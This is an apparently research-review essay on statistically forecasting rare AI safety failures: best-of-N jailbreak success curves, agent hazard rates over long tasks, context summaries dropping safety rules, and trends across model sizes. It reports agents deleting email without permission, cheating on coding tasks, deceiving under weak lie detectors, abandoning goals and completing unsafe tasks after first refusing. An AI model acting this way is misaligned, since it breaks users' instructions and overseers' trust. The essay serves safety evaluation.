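One way to forecast is to draw a line through the success rates at small $N$ and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and a power law may hold only at values of $N$ larger than any tested. The extended lines also often predicted success rates above 100 percent in the paper's tests. The paper proposes fitting the distribution of $p$ instead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method called SABER, built on the same idea.

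SABER assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Near zero this is a power law, and the integral has an exact solution:

$$S(N) = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} \approx c\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Each factor is the share of queries that survive attempt $j+1$ among those that survived the first $j$. The constant $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

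The developer makes $n$ attempts on each query, counts the successes and estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. The likelihood accounts for sampling error, so a query with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a $p$ of 1 in 1,000.

The version that performed best starts from the surviving share measured at $n$ and uses only the exponent from the fit:

$$\hat S(N) = S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

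This anchored estimator does not need $\beta$, and the measured starting point corrects some of the error if the Beta distribution is wrong. Solving for $N$ gives the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. If 30 percent of queries survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 8,800 attempts bring the survivors down to 5 percent. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, it takes about 780,000. (Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula implies the opposite.)

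The tests covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, target model and automated grader. Each combination had 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the success rate at 1,000 attempts accurately. The forecasts of that rate used a sample of only 100 of those attempts per request. The baseline used each request's observed success frequency as its true $p$, so its forecast was zero for any request with no success in 100 attempts.

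SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table. SABER's largest error was 6 points. The baseline is weak because it ignores the queries that matter at large $N$.

A forecast that is off by only a few percentage points can also be far off on the surviving share. In one combination, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 98.7 percent and the forecast was 96.4 percent. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted surviving share was 2.7 times the true one. That difference matters little for deciding whether to release the model at 1,000 attempts, but it matters for choosing which curve to extend further.

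Two results suggest that the Beta distribution is only approximately right. It passed a goodness-of-fit test at the 5 percent level in only nine of the 12 combinations, and the forecast success rate was too low in nine combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues noticed this tendency toward underestimation and left its cause open. An exponent that rises with $N$ would make the forecasts too low.

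### Biroli: an exponent that rises

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed exponent. It uses a model from the physics of glasses in which each query has a barrier and each random variation of the query adds another. The model has five parameters, but only two matter for single attempts on fresh variations: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $E = -\ln p$. Biroli assumes that $E$ is approximately normal across queries, so $p$ is approximately log-normal.

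The survivors after $N$ attempts are mostly queries with $E$ above $\ln N$. The upper tail of a normal distribution falls roughly as

$$S(N) \sim \exp\!\left[-\frac{(\ln N - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right], \qquad -\frac{d\ln S}{d\ln N} \sim \frac{\ln N - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The second expression is the local exponent, the slope of the surviving share on log-log axes at a given $N$. It keeps growing with $\ln N$, because very resistant queries are rarer under a log-normal distribution than under any power law.

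Biroli fitted the model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but tested forecasts that extrapolate from 100 attempts to 10,000 on only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each test used 400 harmful requests. Two automated graders labeled the outputs, and a third set of labels included only outputs that both graders had flagged. The table gives the average log error in the surviving share beyond 100 attempts.

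| Model and grader | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 3B, both agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 7B, both agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The log-normal forecasts were within about 25 percent of the measured share on average, while the Beta forecasts were off by a factor of 1.2 to 2. The log-normal model also did better when Biroli fitted the models to half of the requests and forecast the other half. Its log errors under the two stricter sets of labels were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta model.

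More direct evidence comes from the local exponent itself, measured on the 7B model.

| Attempts | Granite labels | HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A Beta model's local exponent also rises at first, but it levels off at $\alpha$ once $N$ is much larger than $\beta$. With $\beta = 16$, the highest value Feng and colleagues fitted, the exponent reaches 86 percent of $\alpha$ by 100 attempts, so it could not nearly double between 100 and 3,000 attempts, as the measured exponent did under Granite.

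### What 400 requests and an automated grader can show

Biroli's "100 attempts" differ from SABER's. They are 100 variations of each request, and the fit used 300 outputs for each variation, or 30,000 outputs per request. The forecast was for a run with more variations but only 10,000 outputs per request. It therefore doesn't show that a developer with 100 outputs per query could detect a rising exponent.

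A finite set of queries also distorts the far end of the curve. With $K$ queries, the surviving share is an average of $K$ exponentials, and eventually only the most resistant query contributes:

$$S(N) \approx \frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{K}.$$

From that point the share falls exponentially, whatever distribution the queries came from. For the 3B model under Granite labels, the most resistant of the 400 requests had a $p$ of about 1 in 111, so this happens within a few hundred attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported a change from a power law to an exponential and treated it as a property of the attacks. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the change came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the size of the set. The same effect may explain the Llama 3 8B result in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, because no requests are left to follow a power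 law after the model has failed on all 159.

On the 7B model, no single query accounted for more than half of the surviving share up to 5,000 attempts, so the rising exponent in the table isn't due to one query.

The grader's errors are a more serious problem. Biroli checked 500 of the 3B model's outputs by hand and estimated that only 14 percent of those flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79 percent for HarmBench. Among the 20 most resistant requests, only 2 of 97 checked outputs flagged by Granite alone were harmful. The lower end of the distribution under Granite therefore mostly reflects the grader's mistakes. False alarms put a minimum on the apparent $p$ of every query, so the surviving queries run out sooner and the exponent rises. The exponent also rises under HarmBench's stricter labels, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole effect, but about a fifth of HarmBench's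 flags were wrong too.

The choice of curve also matters less when many queries survive every attempt. In a second set of 200 queries, 86 survived all 1,950 attempts under HarmBench labels, and 135 survived when both graders had to agree. Every method forecast the surviving share to within a log error of 0.04, and the log-normal model was within about 0.005.

### Three forecasts from the same 100 attempts

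Suppose 30 percent of queries survive 100 attempts and the local exponent there is 0.4. If the exponent stays at 0.4, the share surviving 10,000 attempts is $0.30 \times 100^{-0.4}$, or 4.8 percent.

If the exponent rises by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in $N$, as it did on Biroli's 7B model between 100 and 1,000 attempts under Granite labels, it averages 0.65 between 100 and 10,000 attempts, and 1.5 percent of queries survive.

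A third possibility is that some queries can never fail, for instance because a filter blocks them before the model answers. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of SABER that includes such queries, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent. Suppose these queries make up 10 percent of the total, and another 20 percent can fail but have not done so after 100 attempts. For the overall exponent to be 0.4 at 100 attempts, that 20 percent must decline with an exponent of 0.6. The share of all queries that have not failed after 10,000 attempts is then $0.10 + 0.20 \times 100^{-0.6}$, or 11.3 percent.

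| Attempts | Fixed exponent | Rising exponent | 10% can never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75% | 0.008% | 10.1% |

In a more general version of the third case, from Kazdan and colleagues, the surviving share may be the sum of two power laws, a large one that declines quickly and a small one that declines slowly. A test with few attempts measures the first exponent, but the share at large $N$ depends on the second. In the extreme case, the slow group can never fail and the second exponent is zero. The overall exponent can therefore rise or fall, and a slow group can partly hide a rise in the exponent of the rest.

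The usual confidence interval doesn't cover these alternatives. For example, if the standard error of $\alpha$ is 0.05, SABER's 95 percent interval for the surviving share at 10,000 attempts runs from 3.0 to 7.5 percent, which excludes both.

### Data that would separate them

Success rates below 100 attempts do little to distinguish a fixed exponent from a rising one, because every candidate curve has to bend in that range. A fixed exponent of 0.4, extended back to a single attempt, would leave an impossible 189 percent of the queries without a success. A test at 1,000 attempts is only slightly better. Predictions from the fixed and rising exponents differ there by about 3 percentage points, less than some of SABER's individual errors, so SABER's accuracy at 1,000 attempts is weak evidence for a fixed exponent at 10,000.

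With 400 queries, about 120 would survive the first 100 attempts. The expected number of survivors after that is:

| Attempts | Fixed exponent | Rising exponent | 10% can never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 36 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 6 | 45 |

Under the fixed exponent, chance would typically move the count by about five at 1,000 attempts and about four at 10,000, so the longer run separates the three cases clearly. The developer can also stop working on a query at its first failure. If the exponent is fixed, going from 100 attempts per query to 10,000 then takes about 300,000 further attempts, compared with almost four million if every query gets the full number.

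Kazdan and colleagues likewise recommend spending attempts on the hardest queries. For a simple estimator of the success rate at $N$ attempts, they show that the best number of attempts on a query is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2N-1}}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is largest at $p = 1/(2N)$, so the most useful queries for forecasting the rate at 10,000 attempts are those where about one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. The developer doesn't know in advance which queries these are, so the paper's procedure always tries the query with the fewest successes so far.

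Feng and colleagues recommend a different design for estimating $\alpha$. In their simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the most precise estimate came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 queries. This design is good if the Beta distribution is correct, but poor for checking whether it is, because ten attempts per query provide almost no information about how many queries have a $p$ near 1 in 10,000. If the local exponent is still changing at the largest tested $N$, a developer may do better not to forecast than to choose a curve.

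A person needs to check the flagged outputs from the last surviving queries. If a grader wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000, a query that can never fail has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of appearing to survive 10,000 attempts. The 10 percent of queries that can never fail in the third case would all appear to fail, and the curve would look like one with a rising exponent. The checker has few outputs to read, because checking can stop at each query's first confirmed failure.

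Even with a perfect grader, no number of attempts can show that a query will never fail. By the rule of three, 10,000 attempts without a failure only put an upper bound on $p$ of about 3 in 10,000. In Biroli's 10,000-attempt runs, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced an output that both graders flagged. The log-normal model assigns these requests a small but positive $p$, but the results are about equally consistent with a true floor, where $p$ is exactly zero. To claim a floor, the developer needs to know of something that blocks those queries every time.

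All three curves also assume that $p$ stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which each attempt uses the results of earlier ones. If an attacker learns from refusals, $p$ can rise during the sequence, and success rates measured on independent attempts may then underestimate the attacker's success rate at every $N$ above 1.

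## Longer contexts and longer tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. Its earlier outputs stay in its context, so its chance of failing can change from one step of a long task to the next. Repeated attempts at a query, by contrast, all start from the same context.

Length can affect the risk of failure in two ways. A run of 10,000 steps has more chances to fail than a run of 100, even if the model behaves identically at every step. A model with 500,000 tokens in its context may also behave differently at any single step. A developer who knows the risk at each step can calculate the first effect, but forecasting the second requires extrapolating to untested conditions.

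### Adding up the risk of each step

The hazard $h_k$ is the probability that a run fails at step $k$, given no failure before it. When the hazards are small, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps is

$$F(n) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-h_k) \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k\right).$$

Suppose 0.01 percent of test runs fail by step 100. If the hazard is constant, it is one in a million per step. If it rises in proportion to the step number, so that $h_k = ck$, the hazards over the first $n$ steps sum to $cn(n+1)/2$, and setting $n = 100$ gives a $c$ of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

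| Steps | Failed, constant hazard | Failed, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

Making a run 100 times as long multiplies the total hazard by 100 in the first case, where the hazard per step is constant, and by about 10,000 in the second, where it rises with each step. Even in the second case, the hazard at step 10,000 is only about 1 in 5,000.

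A hazard can rise this way even if the model never gets worse. Suppose a serious failure requires two errors, each step has the same small chance $q$ of an error, and the agent never corrects the first one. By step $k$ the chance of an earlier error is about $qk$, so the hazard of a serious failure is about $q^2k$. An error rate of 1 in 7,000 per step would produce 0.01 percent failures by step 100 and 42 percent by step 10,000. The second figure is below the 63 percent that a steadily rising hazard would give because the hazard levels off once most runs contain a first error.

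The hazard can also fall as a run continues. If one task in 10,000 fails within its first 100 steps and the others never fail, the overall failure rate stays at 0.01 percent however long the other runs continue.

The timing of the failures helps distinguish these cases, but it takes many runs. Half of the failures in a 100-step test occur by step 50 under the constant hazard and by step 70 under the rising one. Making the data 20 times as probable under the rising hazard as under the constant one requires about 16 failures, which would take about 160,000 runs of 100 steps. A thousand runs of 1,000 steps would use one-sixteenth as many steps and produce an average of one failure under the constant hazard and ten under the rising one.

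Logistic regression can estimate a hazard from step-level data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study when agents choose to end an episode of at most 20 steps. The log-odds of stopping at step $t$ are $\alpha_t$ plus terms for the experimental conditions, and an agent that never stops contributes 20 steps without an event. Because each step has its own $\alpha_t$, the model can fit any pattern over the 20 steps, but it has no value for step 21. To forecast further, a developer must replace the separate $\alpha_t$ values with a trend, which again means choosing a link function.

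Many steps in a long task carry no risk of a serious failure, so *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the opportunities to break a safety rule, such as chances to delete a file. If the hazard is at least $\varepsilon$ at every opportunity, then by the arithmetic of the rule of three, a violation is at least 95 percent likely within about $3/\varepsilon$ opportunities. The paper also proves that a violation is eventually certain if the lower bounds on the hazard add up to infinity. This result doesn't cover a hazard that falls as $1/k^2$ at the $k$th opportunity, because its sum is finite.

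### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to data from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The data covered 170 tasks, mostly in software, and METR measured the length of each by the time a human needs to complete it. Under a constant hazard, an agent's success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

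$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The agent reaches 80 percent success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 percent on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, whereas a constant hazard would give 0.32. Ord judged that the exponential curve fit about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, but did not test this formally. A natural explanation for an exponential curve is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

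Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, in which the hazard falls with time if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put $k$ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

For an agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on 20-hour tasks from 0.1 to 6 percent, but cuts the task length at which the agent reaches 99 percent success from 1.7 minutes to 6 seconds. The data do not show which curve to use, since the Weibull curve fit better for seven of 14 language models and METR's fit better for the rest. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long as the other curve's. As with power-law and exponential trends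 in context length, two curves that fit equally well can give very different predictions in the tail.

The falling hazard in these curves may also come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, which can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, just as averaging over queries turns exponential decay into a power law. Ord's first paper raised this possibility in a footnote. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so the tasks clearly differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the fitted $k$ is only a lower limit on the $k$ within tasks, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks.

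Repeated runs of the same task can help. Let each task have a difficulty $Z$ that does not depend on its length, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. If the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

The probability that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed therefore equals the probability that one run succeeds at length $2^{1/k}t$, whatever the mix of difficulties. Suppose both runs succeed on 40 percent of one-hour tasks. If single runs succeed on 40 percent of two-hour tasks, $k$ is 1 and the hazard is constant. If they succeed on 40 percent of 1.4-hour tasks, $k$ is 2 and the hazard rises. If they succeed on 40 percent of 3.2-hour tasks, $k$ is 0.6 and the hazard falls.

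None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data gave an interval that indicated a falling hazard. In the older data, comparing runs from different batches indicated a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. The newer data are less clear. The standard analysis indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten models, but an analysis of only the tasks that humans had been timed on indicated a rising hazard for none of them.

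Even the positive results depend on treating a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer task. METR's data include no task at two different lengths, so a rising hazard could just mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time humans need.

The data also cover a limited range. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take humans eight hours or more. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a later note, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. These horizons are based on failures to complete a task, which are common, so a developer can't use them to estimate the hazard of a rare harmful action.

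### Errors measured step by step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured hazards directly by scoring every step of a long, easy task. The model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to add two numbers, update a counter and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its context.

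Only one of the three kinds of error became more frequent as the runs went on. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. The rate of errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 percent. The hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. Of the 13 runs with no such error by step 200, 12 made one by step 400, whereas about four would have been expected to at the earlier hazard.

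Part of this rise came from the test's design, because codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps could only do so late in a run, and the model missed many of them. The miss rate didn't rise for codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, where the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. But false alarms on new codes increased, from 1 false alarm in 3,860 steps in the first half to 39 in 3,740 in the second. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen only one false alarm and had no reason to expect a 40-fold increase.

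The counter's clean record under one condition was a poor guide to its reliability under another. It had completed 8,000 steps correctly, which gave a rule-of-three upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.04 percent per step, if the steps were independent. Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs, with a hazard of about 0.7 percent per step. At step 100 the prompts were only about 14 percent longer than before, so total length alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

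Once the counter was wrong, the model rarely corrected it. In a separate experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct value preceded each later record, the model returned to that value within two steps in all 20 runs. The model was small and worked without extended reasoning, so these rates may not hold for larger models.

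*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recovery. It reports that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but rarely notice or reverse the first one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that earlier errors in the context make later ones more likely, and estimates that 20 to 48 percent of failures on three agent benchmarks fit this pattern. If a serious failure requires two errors, both findings imply that its hazard rises during a run, even when the hazard of a first error is constant.

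Late failures also occur in recent, stronger models. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of tool-using agents over long interactions, found unsafe completion rates of 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the models it tested, unsafe behavior often appeared only after several steps that looked safe. Some agents refused at first and later completed the unsafe task, though this was uncommon among the strongest models.

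### Refusals in padded contexts

A developer can isolate the effect of context length by keeping the task the same and adding filler. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step requests and harmless counterparts that uses simulated tools. They used the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, and added 1,000 to 200,000 random tokens after the task description, or fewer where a model could not accept that many. They tested GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast.

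As padding increased, refusal rates on the harmful tasks moved in opposite directions for different models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the tasks without padding and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section, which would leave it near 40 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the context neared the model's maximum, then jumped. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

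Grok 4 Fast also lost the ability to do the tasks. Its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000. Fewer refusals therefore did not mean that it completed more harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent over the full range of context lengths, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its extra refusals. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its abilities continued to decline.

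A trend fitted below 50,000 tokens would have missed most of these changes. For Grok 4 Fast, whose refusals began falling after about 5,000 tokens, it would have predicted the direction of that change but not the collapse in task scores. Bounds based on the steepest slope below 50,000 tokens would probably have failed too, because the steeper changes came at longer contexts.

For GPT-4.1-nano, the paper places the start of the increase at 10,000 tokens in one passage and 50,000 in another. If the refusal rate was still about 5 percent at 50,000 tokens, a trend fitted to results up to that length would have been flat and missed the rise to 40 percent at 200,000. Including the result at 200,000 would have made the forecast too high. A straight line in the log-odds against the logarithm of length, drawn through 5 percent at 50,000 tokens and 40 percent at 200,000, gives 89 percent at 800,000,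 where the actual rate had fallen below 40 percent.

These are common behaviors, and the experiment was far too small to measure rare ones. It used 44 distinct tasks with at least three random seeds, which is enough to detect a change from 5 to 40 percent but not from one in a million to one in ten thousand. We also cannot infer the change in a rare rate from the change in a common one. A fall in refusals from 80 to 40 percent multiplies the odds of compliance by 6, and a fall to 10 percent multiplies them by 36. If the same factor applied to every request, the model would answer a one-in-a-million request 6 or 36 times in a million attempts. But the padding might affect only borderline requests, or it might have its largest effect on requests that the model almost always refuses.

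### Why a trend in length can break

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models train mostly on short sequences, so long ones are unlike their training data. Performance can then break down well before the advertised context limit. Grok 4 Fast accepts two million tokens, but its scores had collapsed by the time the context reached 100,000.

Another possible cause is how a model represents position. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each token's internal vectors by angles proportional to the token's position. When the model compares tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, the result depends on the angles $(m-n)\theta_j$, where each pair $j$ has its own rate $\theta_j$. The slowest pairs can take tens of thousands of tokens to complete one turn. A model trained only on shorter sequences was not trained on the remaining angles, so its behavior there may not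 follow the earlier trend. Developers can slow the rotations and train further on longer sequences, which may shift or soften the break. Hadeliya and colleagues could test neither explanation because they accessed the models through commercial interfaces.

In many agents, when the context is nearly full, the software around the model asks a model to summarize the work so far, then discards the original and continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an email agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. Before the first summary, at about 100,000 tokens, none of 100 sessions contained an unauthorized deletion, which puts an upper bound of about 3 percent on the rate. After the summary, 30 of the 100 sessions did, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait for permission. Restating the instruction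 after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13.

Agents tend to lose more of their instructions as their context is summarized more times. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing an average of 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.7.

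Task scores did not reveal the lost rules. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores barely changed whether the software summarized at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the context. An agent that loses a rule may not break it, and in these runs the cheating began before the first summary. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries also dropped about 36 percent of users' instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, compared with 6 percent of their requirements about what to build.

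Summaries also let a task get longer without its context getting longer. An agent whose software summarizes at 160,000 tokens can process millions of tokens without ever having more than 160,000 in its context. In a forecast based on context length, that run would fall within the tested range even if no test run had reached a second summary. The number of summaries should therefore be a separate covariate.

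An instruction's position in the context matters, as well as the context's total length. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding before the task description did less damage than padding after it, probably because the instructions stayed close to where the model had to act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that repeating the original request and image just before the final decision reduced failures to refuse by an average of 7.6 percent in models that handle images.

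Shen and colleagues used 103 tasks to separate the effect of context length from the effect of where a safety rule appears in the context. Each task had a safety rule, and the user either repeated it when resuming the task or left it only in earlier messages. The table gives the share of GPT-5.5's runs that completed the task but broke the rule.

| Where the rule appears | Short history | Long history |
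|---|---|---|
| Repeated when the task resumes | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Only in earlier messages | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Neither change had any effect alone. A developer who tested the other three combinations and assumed the effects add up would have forecast 1 percent for the fourth. The same calculation gives forecasts that are far too low for all of the other six models except Llama-3.1-8B. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, so a break of this kind can appear well within the range of lengths developers usually test.

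The content of the context can matter as much as its length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.46 at the greatest depth it tested exhaustively to 0.28 in longer sampled conversations. The downward trend continued, but the longer conversations also accumulated hostile requests and the model's own unsafe answers. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a simulated trading task kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the work of a weaker agent that had already abandoned it.

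*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to how full the context was.

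## Larger models and modified models

A developer can test a context of any length up to the model's limit, but a family of models usually has only three to eight sizes. To forecast how often the next, larger model will fail, the developer has to extrapolate from those few models. Their training often differs as well, so an apparent effect of size may be due to training.

### What three sizes can test

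Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters produce 100, 30 and 5 serious failures per 100,000 queries, and the developer wants to forecast the rate for a model with 1 trillion parameters. A straight line on log-log axes passes within 22 percent of all three rates and gives a forecast of 1.2 failures per 100,000 queries.

Fitting the line's two parameters to three model sizes leaves only one number to test the fit, the difference between the effects of the two tenfold increases in size. That number is also the only basis for estimating the scatter, so the 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. At 1,000B, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 130 failures per 100,000. The upper end is above the smallest model's rate, so the data don't establish that the 1,000B model would fail less often than the smallest. The interval also assumes that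 the relationship is a straight line.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of such a slope. Let $\sigma$ be the typical scatter, in natural logarithms, of the measurements around the line. If the sizes are spread evenly over a hundredfold range, the 95 percent interval for the slope is $\pm 0.87\sigma$ with five sizes and $\pm 3.9\sigma$ with three. To estimate the slope to within 0.1 with five sizes, the developer needs a scatter of about 11 percent, which takes at least 80 failures per size. At 5 failures per 100,000 queries, that means about 1.6 million queries per size. More queries don't reduce scatter caused by a model whose true failure rate lies off the line.

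*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small agents repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its six models were too few to reliably estimate the model size at which this tendency would vanish. A linear fit against the logarithm of model size gave 37.6B parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved the estimate anywhere from 20B to 79B. The paper reports the figure only to argue against relying on it.

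A trend can also reverse beyond the tested sizes. Suppose common failures become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in model size, starting from 1,000 per million queries at 1B. A rarer kind of failure occurs once per million queries at 1B, and its rate grows with the square root of size. The total is 1,001 per million at 1B, 103 at 10B and 20 at 100B. A power law fitted to these totals forecasts 2.5 per million at 1,000B, but the true total is 33. Canale proves that if a quantity is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a power law fitted to smaller models underestimates it for every larger model.

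### Behaviors that move in different directions

Canale scored seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, on two-choice questions. Base models have not yet been trained to act as assistants. As size increased, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61 to 96 percent, the share of false answers fell from 53 to 12 percent, and the share that expressed a risky disposition, such as seeking power, stayed between 37 and 48 percent. A forecast for one of these behaviors would have been no use for predicting the other two, even within this one model family.

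The choice of test questions can also change the size of the trend. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new adversarial prompts and found that the share of unsafe responses in the Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2 percent at 1B to 14.5 percent at 27B. On fixed public benchmarks, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum, those two models differed by only 1.1 points. But the new prompts were ones on which other models had disagreed, so the 6.2 and 14.5 percent rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

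*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used the same training recipe for five Llama models, from 1B to 405B, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B. The reward followed simulated human preferences, which favored a deceptive answer unless a lie detector had flagged it. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies, undetected deceptive responses fell from 34 percent of all responses in the smallest Llama to 14 percent in the largest. When the detector caught 70 percent or fewer, the Qwen3 models showed no significant trend with model size.

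The decline was the net result of two opposing effects. At lower detection rates, larger reward models (the models that score answers during training) learned the preference for undetected lies more accurately, which tended to increase deception. But larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and this effect was stronger. It may not remain stronger in even larger models.

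Testing more sizes can overturn a published trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts based on a model's internal activity. Across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters, the paper reported a power law that would allow forecasts for larger models. It excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing concerns that their training data had included test data.

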